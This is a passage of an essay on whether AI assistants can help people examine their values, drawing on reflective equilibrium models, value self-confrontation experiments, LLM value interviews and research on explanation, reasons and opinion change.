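| | Ruth keeps the principle | Ruth keeps her verdicts |
|---|---|---|
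| Commitments reversed | Flat and stepladder | The principle |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.975** | 0.856 |
| Z with weights 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.900 | **0.950** |

Ruth's statements and the logic were the same both times. Only the weights differed, and nothing in her conversation settles what they should be. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the right weights vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. They concede that if people choose, the method gives little specific advice and may look arbitrary. A developer who built this model into an assistant and kept the default weights would be steering Ruth, probably without knowing it. It would be more honest to show her both columns of the table.

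The model also leaves out the principle that Ruth would most likely adopt. She might say that adults may run any risk they have knowingly chosen, which would let her son climb and leave her mother's case undecided. The program can't find this principle because it isn't on the list of sentences, which is fixed from the start. The program also counts every commitment equally, although Ruth presumably cares more about where her mother lives than about the stepladder. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this second limit and say that giving commitments different strengths would be straightforward.

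The computation required also grows quickly with the number of sentences. Ruth can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, which gives 81 possible sets of commitments for four sentences and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Beisbart and colleagues suggest rules that need less computation, such as changing at most one commitment at a time, which is also closer to how people revise their views.

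### Tidying up a bad starting point

In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium without a mistake and still end up with views that nobody should hold. Their example is a person who starts out believing that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If that belief survives every adjustment, the person has reached reflective equilibrium, but the belief is no more reasonable than before. The person needed a decent starting point, which the method doesn't supply.

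The objection applies to much more ordinary people. Suppose Ruth's brother holds that families should do whatever costs them least, and that their mother should go into the cheapest home available. If that home is the family's least expensive option, one principle accounts for everything he thinks, and he scores 1 on all three measures before he uses the program. An inconsistency checker would find nothing to flag in his views, but it would repeatedly interrupt Ruth, who has more commitments to reconcile because she cares about more things.

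Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, reply that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. One further requirement is respect for the commitments a person starts with, which Beisbart and colleagues build into their model as faithfulness. Baumberger and Brun cite the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that these commitments have some credibility of their own. This requirement rules out a neat system that has nothing to do with what its inventor believes. It doesn't help with the random killer or the brother, because it protects everyone's starting convictions equally, however bad they are.

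The wide version of the method works better because it would make the brother consider arguments that his mother's interests count as much as his own bank balance. Beisbart and colleagues say their model could include a fixed background theory that the person's commitments must not contradict. That would rule out the brother's position, but whoever chose the theory would have decided the matter in advance. The method works better outside ethics. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) trace it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference. Most people start with fairly good judgements about which simple inferences are valid, but it's harder to be as confident in their moral judgements.

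Critics have also said that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because it lets people keep most of what they already believe. Beisbart and colleagues answer that how conservative it is depends on the weights. The two versions of Ruth partly support this, since she reversed half of her initial commitments when faithfulness had little weight. But someone whose bad commitments already fit together, like the brother, won't change them whatever the weights are.

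A brother and sister can each make their own commitments coherent and still disagree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which each member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium individually. They found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

These objections count against treating coherence as proof that a view is right. An assistant can still treat a conflict between Ruth's commitments as a reason for her to reexamine them, as long as it doesn't treat the absence of conflict as any reassurance that they are right.

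### Showing students a conflict in their values

The best-known psychological evidence on how people respond when shown a conflict between their commitments comes from Rokeach's value self-confrontation experiments at Michigan State University, which began in the 1960s. Rokeach wanted to expose inconsistencies that people already had but hadn't noticed. Other researchers at the time usually created an inconsistency, by getting people to act against their attitudes or by telling them that someone they respected disagreed with them.

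*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), a doctoral thesis from Rokeach's group, describes the procedure. Students ranked 18 values by importance and guessed how other students at the university would rank them. They then saw the actual average rankings, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter told them this suggested that students were much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's. The students then stated their position on the civil rights movement and saw a second table, which showed that everyone tended to rank freedom high, but opponents of civil rights put equality very low, while activists put it above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might care a great deal about their own freedom but be "indifferent to other people's freedom". Finally, the students compared these results with their own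 rankings. A control group only ranked the values.

The effects of the single session lasted more than a year. After 15 to 17 months, students who had gone through it ranked equality an average of 2.7 places higher than before and freedom 1.6 places higher, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 in the control group. The participants' attitudes had also become more favourable to racial equality, and as late as 21 months afterwards they were more likely than the control group to do things such as join the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

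The students may not have been inconsistent. A student can rank freedom above equality without contradicting herself, and she might do so because she wants freedom for everybody. The experimenter interpreted a difference in rank as selfishness and accused the students of it. It's also odd that freedom rose in their rankings, since the message implied that they already cared too much about their own freedom. They had just seen a table with freedom at the top, and some may have moved their rankings closer to their classmates'.

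McLellan tested which parts of the procedure mattered in a study that 287 students completed. Four weeks after the full session, students ranked equality 1.87 places higher than the control group did, and freedom 0.88 places higher. Students who saw the same tables but had to write their own interpretations ranked both values within about a quarter of a place of the control group. The procedure also failed when the experimenter supplied the interpretation but no figures about other students. It partly worked for students who never ranked their own values during the session. They ranked freedom 1.42 places higher than the control group did, and equality 0.82 places higher, though the equality difference was only marginally significant.

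So the students didn't need feedback about themselves, which is strange for a method called self-confrontation, but they did need the experimenter's interpretation and the information about their peers. McLellan argues that people already know their own values, need their peers' rankings to make sense of the list, and defend themselves against an unwelcome conclusion until somebody states it. Of the 62 students who wrote their own interpretations, only 21 wrote something like the official one, and among the 16 who ranked both values low, just one did. They may have been defensive, or the official interpretation may not have been obvious. McLellan's coders marked as incorrect the suggestion that white people don't care about equality because they already have it, which seems at least as plausible as the answer they wanted. The results would look much the same if the students had responded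 to social pressure.

A separate experiment at Michigan State replaced freedom with happiness in the message, and students still came to value equality more. When the message also replaced civil rights with labour unions, students changed no more than the control group. This suggests that exposing an inconsistency isn't enough. The accusation of selfishness probably hurt more when it concerned civil rights.

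The effects of pressure from an experimenter don't always last, however. McLellan describes how a researcher named Waddell tried to make Black students at a southern university more militant, partly by presenting their concern for world peace as unrealistic. Their rankings differed from a control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan suggests that the message failed because it didn't fit how the students saw themselves. If so, the method can move people only towards what they already want to be.

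Later researchers used the method to help people lose weight, a goal that the participants presumably shared. In *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss*, 87 overweight adults went through self-confrontation, joined a discussion group or received no treatment. A preliminary study had found that successful dieters valued wisdom more than happiness. The self-confrontation group lost more weight than the others over two months, and the loss persisted for another year. Changes in their values suggested that giving wisdom more weight relative to happiness had helped.

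McLellan's students had much less chance to agree to the goal. Their information sheet said there was "no intent on our part to deceive" anyone, and described the project as a study of human beliefs and values. After the last session they received a printout of their original rankings, with some averages for comparison. The researchers didn't mention that they had expected the rankings to change.

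## Can a language model find out what a person values by interviewing them?

In about 15 minutes, a language model can lead nearly anyone to a written statement of a value that they accept as their own. It is much harder to show that they held this value before the conversation. McLellan's students changed much more when an experimenter interpreted the tables for them, and a model also interprets when it summarizes a person's scattered answers.

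### From a slogan to a card

A value interview is a conversation meant to find and record what a person values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed one to help decide how ChatGPT should answer contentious questions. The interview therefore serves the people who train a model more than the person answering, although participants said that afterwards they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

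Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to be a place where they can talk intimately, but only the second criterion reflects a value. Their final definition of a person's value is a set of things she attends to when making a certain kind of choice, where she considers attending to them part of living well. This is narrower than Schwartz's idea of a value, which applies across many situations. Under this definition, two people who both prize honesty may have different values if one attends to the limits of her evidence and the other to whether her words feel true to herself.

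The participant first picks one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or one about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. The participant then says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Most people offer a goal, a rule or a slogan at this stage.

The interviewer, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, usually then asks what the person pays attention to when making choices based on the value they mentioned. If they reply with another slogan or rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they can't answer, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value or, if they can't think of one, about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot then checks that the person cares about the things on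 the resulting list for their own sake. A separate prompt turns the list into a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and the things to pay attention to. The person can ask for changes to the card.

If Ruth began by saying "You don't put your mother in a home", the chatbot might ask what she looks for when she decides how to treat her mother. She could end up with a card about noticing when her mother wants help and when she wants to be left alone.

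Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview 500 Americans about their values, using a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Of these, 97% finished with a values card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. People who opened with highly ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else.

One participant answered the question about abortion by writing that life is sacred to God and that the girl "would be committing murder". The chatbot asked for a decision she had made based on these values, and she replied with the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She then described how her faith had matured, how scared she had been, and how she thinks about other people's feelings.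 She added that the Bible offers guidance on almost anything. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said it did both.

The card, called "Religious Adherence", instructed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs and to attend to things such as "feelings of loyalty and blessing". She accepted this for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card covered only her own values and asked whether she was satisfied with it. When she said no, it explained and asked again. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

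The questions did get her to say more than the slogan, since her story about college reveals far more about her than the word "murder" does. But the card contains very little of that story. It leaves out her fear, her concern for other people and her belief that life is sacred. She never mentioned loyalty or blessing in the conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success, and by their measure it was, because she reached a card.

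### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues then connect the cards in a "moral graph". An arrow runs from one card to another if most participants who judge the pair agree that the second value is wiser in a given context. The researchers call the second value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the first, because the second clarifies what was important about the first or balances it against something else.

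Participants would find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser. On the homework question, participants saw a gain in wisdom when someone moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, since both aim at a sense of achievement, but not when someone moved from curiosity to a healthy family environment, which is a different concern. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, with one small loop. An algorithm called PageRank then ranks the cards by passing support along the arrows, so a vote for one card also helps any card that people consider wiser.

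Someone examining her own values could use such a graph for suggestions. Ruth might learn that people who started with "keep your promises to your parents" often thought it wiser to ask what the promise was meant to protect. However, Klingefjord and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the two values don't get equal treatment, because participants read a case only for the second. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much.

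They also showed participants their own card between two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. What appears to be the same figure is described in an appendix as the share of people who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can accept that she lost a fair vote and still think the voters were wrong.

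### Inferring values from ordinary chat

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried to learn people's values without interviewing them about values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to behave like a good friend, and the instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages, on subjects from rodeos to burnout. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which divides his ten kinds of value into 19. A language model then filled in the same questionnaire for each person, using only the chats, and the participants examined its answers and reasons in a long interview.

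Thirteen of the twenty participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but the model's agreement with their own questionnaires was less impressive. It gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two sets of random answers would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. Some values are also easy to guess because most people rate them highly. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came within one point three-quarters of the time, but it scored 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. Its highest scores on that measure were for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). Its overall profiles correlated moderately with the participants' own, at about 0.58.

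The model also overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition, a bias that Yun and colleagues suspect comes from its training data. Such a model might give more weight to Ruth's remark about her son's freedom to climb than to her sense of what a daughter is supposed to do.

Many of the individual mistakes came from inferring too much from small details or from what people hadn't mentioned. One man rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another rated caring for nature 6 and also got a 2, though he had talked to Day about meditation, which to him was obviously connected with nature. A value interview has a clear advantage here because the interviewer can ask people about a value directly.

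The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. One participant realised she had misread some of its questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. When participants compared the two charts without knowing which was which, fifteen preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire answers and five preferred the model's.

### Choosing the most informative question

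An interviewer with fifteen minutes has to choose which questions to ask. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies a method from the statistical design of experiments, in which each question is an experiment and the best question is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, in units called bits. Choosing among two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and choosing among four takes two. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it, minus the average entropy that will remain afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

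Expected gain = H(before) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose an assistant thinks Ruth has one main reason for wanting her mother to move. It considers four reasons equally likely: her mother's safety, Ruth's own peace of mind about the falls, the cold flat and her mother's loneliness. The entropy is therefore two bits.

| Question | Reasons that predict "yes" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
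| Do you want her to be happy? | All four | 0 bits |
| Is it mainly the cold? | The cold flat | 0.81 bits |
| If she could never fall again, would you still want her to move? | The cold flat, loneliness | 1 bit |

The first question is useless because the assistant already has the answer. The second would leave only one possibility if Ruth said yes, but there is a three-in-four chance that she will say no, which would leave three. The third always leaves two, which is better than the second question's average of 2.5.

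The arithmetic depends on the assistant's guesses about Ruth. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* warns that a model's distribution of possibilities may be biased and fail to represent what the person wants. If Ruth's real reason is that she's worn out from driving over three times a week, and the assistant's list doesn't include it, the assistant will ask efficient questions and arrive at the wrong answer. People's answers are also less clear-cut than those in the table. *BED-LLM* (2025), which develops a similar method, notes that an earlier version with strictly yes-or-no preferences wouldn't suit people with vague profiles.

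The method also measures only what the assistant learns. The question "Do you want her to be happy?" scores zero, but it may be the better one for a Socratic assistant to ask, because it could make Ruth stop and think about what would make her mother happy.

### Interviews on a large scale

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to talk to an AI interviewer about what they wanted and feared from AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages over one week. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the replies. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into a category.

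The follow-up questions changed what people said they wanted. Many began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped this would make possible, a wish to automate e-mails became a wish for more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

This resembles Klingefjord and colleagues' question about the good thing behind a rule, and it has the same weakness. Someone who is asked what automating her e-mails would enable can hardly answer "fewer e-mails". She more or less has to name a larger purpose, and family is an obvious one. That may well be the true answer, but some people want to automate their e-mails only because they hate dealing with them.

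The number of interviews is also a poor measure of their quality. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer. Both interviewed students by text about asking for help with academic work. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions, and its students wrote roughly 65% more in total. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. The human interviewers had some training but weren't experts, and the AI ran on a small model that malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded all four AI interviews from that day.

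That is encouraging for interviews about what happened to someone, but interviews about values depend more on follow-up questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive subjects, where people may want to look good in front of a human, but also for studies in which follow-up questions aren't pivotal and emotion isn't central. Ruth's conversation would cover a sensitive subject, but follow-up questions would be pivotal and emotion would be central.

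### Did the person hold the value already?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on the work of Klingefjord and colleagues, describes their interview as filtering out slogans to reveal the criteria underneath. If the criteria were already there, as "reveal" implies, a second interview should find them again. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report interviewing anyone twice, so the nearest evidence comes from studies that asked people to make the same moral choices more than once.

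In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many years of life a transplant would give them, how much they drank and how many children depended on them. More than 400 people completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and they changed more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), repeated such choices on ten occasions and also found that people's answers were unstable.

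Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices to see what was changing. Some people seemed to settle on fewer factors as the sessions went on, which might reflect thought or only boredom. Others' choices seemed to vary at random. Most answers were stable, so people do have some values before an interview begins. Answers to hard cases are less stable, and those are the cases people want help with. If Ruth would give a different answer to the question about falls one time in five, the question's expected information gain drops from 1 bit to 0.28, and an assistant would have to ask about the matter in several ways before drawing a conclusion.

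Participants' approval of a card is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often fail to notice when someone misreports their views to them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI replies and then had to justify their choice. In 200 trials the screen showed them the reply they had rejected, and they didn't report the switch in 91% of them. They had much less reason to care about those replies than about their own morals, and 40% showed some sign of awareness, so a person who doesn't report a mistake may still have noticed it. Wu also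 cites experiments in which reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. Accepting an inaccurate values card could therefore change a person's values to match it.

Cards are also pleasant to read because they describe people at their most thoughtful. People accept vague, general descriptions of personality as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) extends this to AI, reporting that people found fictitious predictions about themselves more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive.

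Klingefjord and colleagues' procedure accidentally tested whether people would accept a card written for someone else. Before showing a participant her new card, the software searched for a similar one from an earlier participant, and showed her that one instead if it classified the two values as the same. Ninety-five percent of participants said that this card represented them well. The software may have matched the cards accurately, or people may not be very particular about the wording. Participants also chose which cards would be wise to apply to their question, and picked 38.2% of those written for that question and 38.3% of those written for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards were too general to belong to any particular situation.

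However, those same participants turned down more than 60% of the cards they saw. Yun and colleagues had a model answer personal questions in the style of each participant. Participants then rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how the model had produced it. Answers based on the person's chats averaged 4.83, answers based on random values 3.70, and answers designed to be the person's opposite 2.27. So people can usually recognise a description that is badly wrong. The random answers still scored above the middle of the scale, and some participants said this was because the answers sounded nice or general.

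A persuasive reason can make a wrong description harder to reject. One man in the study had rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6 in importance. The model gave it a 2 on the grounds that he never thought about it, but the subject had just never come up in his chats. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." To learn what he valued, an interviewer would have had to ask him about it before offering an explanation. Even then, a single answer wouldn't have shown whether the 5 or the 2 was more accurate.

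## Do explaining a view and arguing the other side change it?

Asking people about an opinion can change it, and how it changes depends partly on what they have to do to answer. A Socratic assistant could ask Ruth to explain step by step how her plan would work, to give her reasons for it, or to consider how the opposite could be right. Psychologists have tried all three, though mostly in questionnaires rather than conversations.

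| Request | What the assistant might ask Ruth | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it works | "If your mother got up at three in the morning in the care home, what would happen next?" | People rate their own understanding lower |
| Give your reasons | "Why does it matter to keep a promise to your mother?" | People rate the value differently, while opinions on policies stay put or harden |
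| Consider the opposite | "How could leaving her in the flat turn out to be right?" | People judge new evidence less one-sidedly |

Asking people to explain a policy doesn't reliably produce moderation, meaning a shift in their stated opinions towards the middle of a scale. Researchers had hoped it would also have this effect.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as described in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021), participants rated how well they understood devices such as a cylinder lock, wrote a detailed causal explanation of how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Participants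 overestimated their understanding of devices and of natural processes such as earthquakes, but judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and cookie recipes more accurately. People seem to overestimate their understanding partly because they mistake seeing the parts of a device for knowing how they work together. In a later study, almost half of the participants couldn't correctly fill in the missing parts of a drawing of a bicycle, and expert cyclists did no better than the others.

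An explanation prompt requires a fuller answer than an ordinary "how?" Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, told people to state "how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". Ruth thinks her mother will be safe in a care home. If she had to describe a night there as a chain like this, she might find that she doesn't know whether anyone would hear her mother get up.

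### Explaining a policy

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the idea to politics. They suspected that people often hold strong opinions about complicated policies because they have too simple a picture of how the policies work. Trying to explain one should make them less sure of themselves, and therefore more moderate. (They cite an earlier experiment in which people who rated six features of a chocolate-chip cookie gave less extreme verdicts on it than people who rated two.)

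In Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment, 198 Americans each explained two policies from a list of six, which included a flat tax and sanctions on Iran. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured extremity as the distance, from 0 to 3, between a person's opinion and the middle of another seven-point scale. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. That is equivalent to about 13 in every 100 opinions moving one point towards the middle while the rest stayed the same.

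Some of these people may have toned down their answers because they felt they ought to after writing an embarrassing explanation. Fernbach and colleagues therefore had the other 111 participants give their opinions only after explaining. The extremity of those opinions averaged 1.19, compared with 1.41 for the first group before explaining. This difference accounted for 2% of the variation in extremity and was only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

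In the second experiment, 47 of the 112 people in the analysis explained how policies worked, and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Opinions became more moderate among those who explained and didn't change among those who gave reasons. The evidence for a difference between the two groups was again borderline. Fernbach and colleagues report a probability below 5%, but the test statistic they give corresponds to about 5.1%. The type of request accounted for 3.4% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

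In the third experiment, 92 people explained a policy or gave reasons, and then received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or donate to a campaign group. Among people who started with the most extreme opinions, those who explained were less likely to donate than those who gave reasons.

### The replications

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to repeat these results in preregistered studies with larger samples. They ran the comparison between explaining and giving reasons twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and the donation experiment with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions were no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

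*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three more replications with 5,139 people in Hong Kong, run in the aftermath of its political conflict and on more controversial issues. Participants' positions were more extreme when they had explained how they understood a policy.

Yılmaz also ran two replications in Turkey, with 241 and 250 participants. Explaining didn't moderate opinions significantly more than giving reasons did. In the first replication, extremity on non-moral issues fell by an average of 0.10 among students who explained and rose by 0.01 among those who gave reasons. However, of the 102 students whom Yılmaz told to explain four policies causally, 40 didn't do so for any of them. A chatbot could detect this and ask again, so a conversation might work better than a questionnaire, though it might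 also annoy people more.

Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, lists several successful replications and thinks the weight of evidence favours a moderating effect. He includes Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, but their *I Know That I Know Nothing* tested a different idea, that explaining policies would weaken people's prejudice towards those who disagree with them. Their first preregistered experiment, with 296 people, didn't support it. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists only the attempts by Crawford and Ruscio and by Walker and colleagues, and classes both as failures. It is hard to agree with Levy, because the original results were so close to the threshold and much larger studies found no moderation, or the reverse. If an assistant asked Ruth to explain how a care home would keep her mother safe,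 she would most likely admit to knowing less about care homes than she thought, but still want one.

### What a failed explanation does to confidence

The drop in self-rated understanding is more dependable, but it doesn't always mean that people have discovered a gap in their knowledge of what they tried to explain. Meyers and colleagues had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device people had explained and for the ones they hadn't. Across the three experiments, ratings fell even for unrelated subjects. For example, after trying to explain a zip, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Because people often give lower ratings the second time anyway, two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing. Meyers and colleagues still found an effect of explaining.

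*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, suggests that explaining something may lower people's confidence in two ways. For the items people had explained, their ratings of their own understanding fell more if they had claimed to understand much more than their explanation showed, as judged by ChatGPT. The other items showed no such relationship. So a failed explanation seems to correct people's confidence about the thing they explained and to lower it more indiscriminately about everything else. If Ruth couldn't describe a night in the care home, she would have good reason to be less sure about care homes, but she might also become less sure of what her mother wants, without good reason.

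Lower confidence doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, expected people to respond more to an argument about a policy if they had first tried to explain the policy, but they responded less. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of their own in which people who had to explain an economic issue then revised their opinions more when a view came from professional economists than when the same view came from members of the public. If both results hold up, a failed explanation may make people less receptive to arguments but more willing to defer to experts. That would be a drawback for an assistant meant to help users think for themselves.

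None of these experiments shows that people understood anything better afterwards. Explaining a subject can help people learn it, and Meyers and colleagues cite evidence that it often works better than reading the material twice. But those learners have the material in front of them, whereas Ruth would need to find out what the care home does at night. An assistant that only asked her for an explanation would show her that she didn't know this, without helping her find out.

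### Consequences and protected values

Steven Sloman, one of the researchers on the original policy experiments, has suggested that explaining moderates only some kinds of opinion. As Levy recounts, Sloman and Vives (2022) asked people about four policies. The researchers expected opinions on cancelling student debt and capping prescription drug prices to depend on what people thought the policies would achieve. They expected those on background checks for gun buyers and stricter conditions for US citizenship to express protected values. Explaining the policies lowered people's ratings of their understanding of all four, but moderated their opinions only on student debt and drug prices.

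The distinction makes sense because someone who wants a price cap to help poor patients has a reason to reconsider if she can't explain how it would reach them. That failure may not move someone who thinks the cap is simply right, since she never supported it for its effects. Ruth holds views of both kinds. Asking her to explain can test "She'll be safer in a home", which is a claim about consequences, but "You don't break a promise to your mother" gives her no mechanism to explain.

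Sloman and Vives also use the distinction to explain the failed replications. Crawford and Ruscio tested the same policies eight years after the original experiments, and by then opinions that once depended on consequences may have become signs of party loyalty. Levy finds this plausible. It would be more convincing if somebody had measured this change before running the replication, since almost any failure could be explained this way afterwards.

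Other results count against the theory. Yılmaz chose issues by asking 69 students how far their opinions rested on moral convictions. The moral issues included an abortion ban and support for Syrian refugees, and the non-moral ones included interest rates and the decision not to change the clocks. Few people can have a sacred value about daylight saving time, yet explaining moderated opinions no more on the non-moral issues than on the moral ones. Yılmaz also wrote to Sloman about some unpublished studies, whose results were mixed. In one, opinions moderated only on issues where people cared about consequences, as the theory predicts. In another, people's ratings of their understanding fell only for the value-based issues. In a third, opinions on the consequence-based issues became more extreme.

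Levy worries instead that losing confidence may leave people worse off. Hardly anyone can explain how a vaccine works, let alone how a country makes, ships and pays for enough of it. People who support vaccination are still usually justified, because they rely on others who do know. When they find they can't explain it, they should conclude that their support rests on trust, and keep supporting it. Similarly, if a doctor has told Ruth that another fall could kill her mother, Ruth doesn't need to explain what a fall does to an elderly hip before taking the warning seriously. Levy accepts that expert opinion is unreliable in some fields, and that people who lose confidence there may be better off.

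Levy's argument is strongest if failing to explain a policy reduces people's support for it, but that finding is disputed. Crawford and Ruscio's participants admitted that they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but they kept their opinions. By Levy's standards, many of them may have been right to do so.

### Asking for reasons

Giving reasons is much easier than explaining a mechanism. Fernbach and colleagues point out that a reason can be a general principle, a value or something a person has heard, none of which requires much knowledge of the policy. On average, their participants' opinions didn't change when they listed reasons, but participants whose reason was just an evaluation of the policy became more extreme in their views. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people hold their beliefs more strongly after justifying them.

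People's ratings of their values seem less settled. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested their suggestion that people have few arguments ready for their values, as with truisms. They predicted that people who had to analyse their reasons for a value would then rate it differently. This happened in their first experiment. In the second, ratings changed only among people who hadn't received supporting arguments from the researchers. That fits the theory, because people who already have arguments don't need to come up with them on the spot.

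In the third experiment, Maio and Olson found the effect across people with a range of personal characteristics. They also compared the value ratings with people's attitudes on related matters. Among high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to suit their company, ratings made after analysing reasons predicted those attitudes less well than ratings made before. For everyone else, the new ratings could be an improvement or could reflect whichever reasons happened to come to mind.

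A value interview that asks "Why is that important to you?" may therefore change the priorities it is meant to record. An interviewer could reduce the problem by asking people to rate their values before they give reasons, and again a few days later. Giving people arguments for their values might also keep the ratings steady, as in Maio and Olson's second experiment, but then the assistant would be arguing for a position.

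Reasons can also affect what people do. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior: The motivating effect of reasons*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) ran two experiments on whether people act on a value more when they have the reasons for it in mind than when they have only the value in mind. As the subtitle indicates, people do. If someone like Ruth thinks she should visit her mother on Sundays but keeps not going, asking her why the visits matter may help more than pointing out that she missed two.

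People are also harder to persuade against a value when they already have arguments for it. In *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003), people read a message attacking equality. Those who had first prepared a defence of equality, either by building a positive case or by refuting objections, were less persuaded than those who had prepared none. So the order of an assistant's questions could matter. If it asks Ruth why promises are important before asking whether this promise should bind her, she may defend the promise more firmly than if it had asked in the reverse order.

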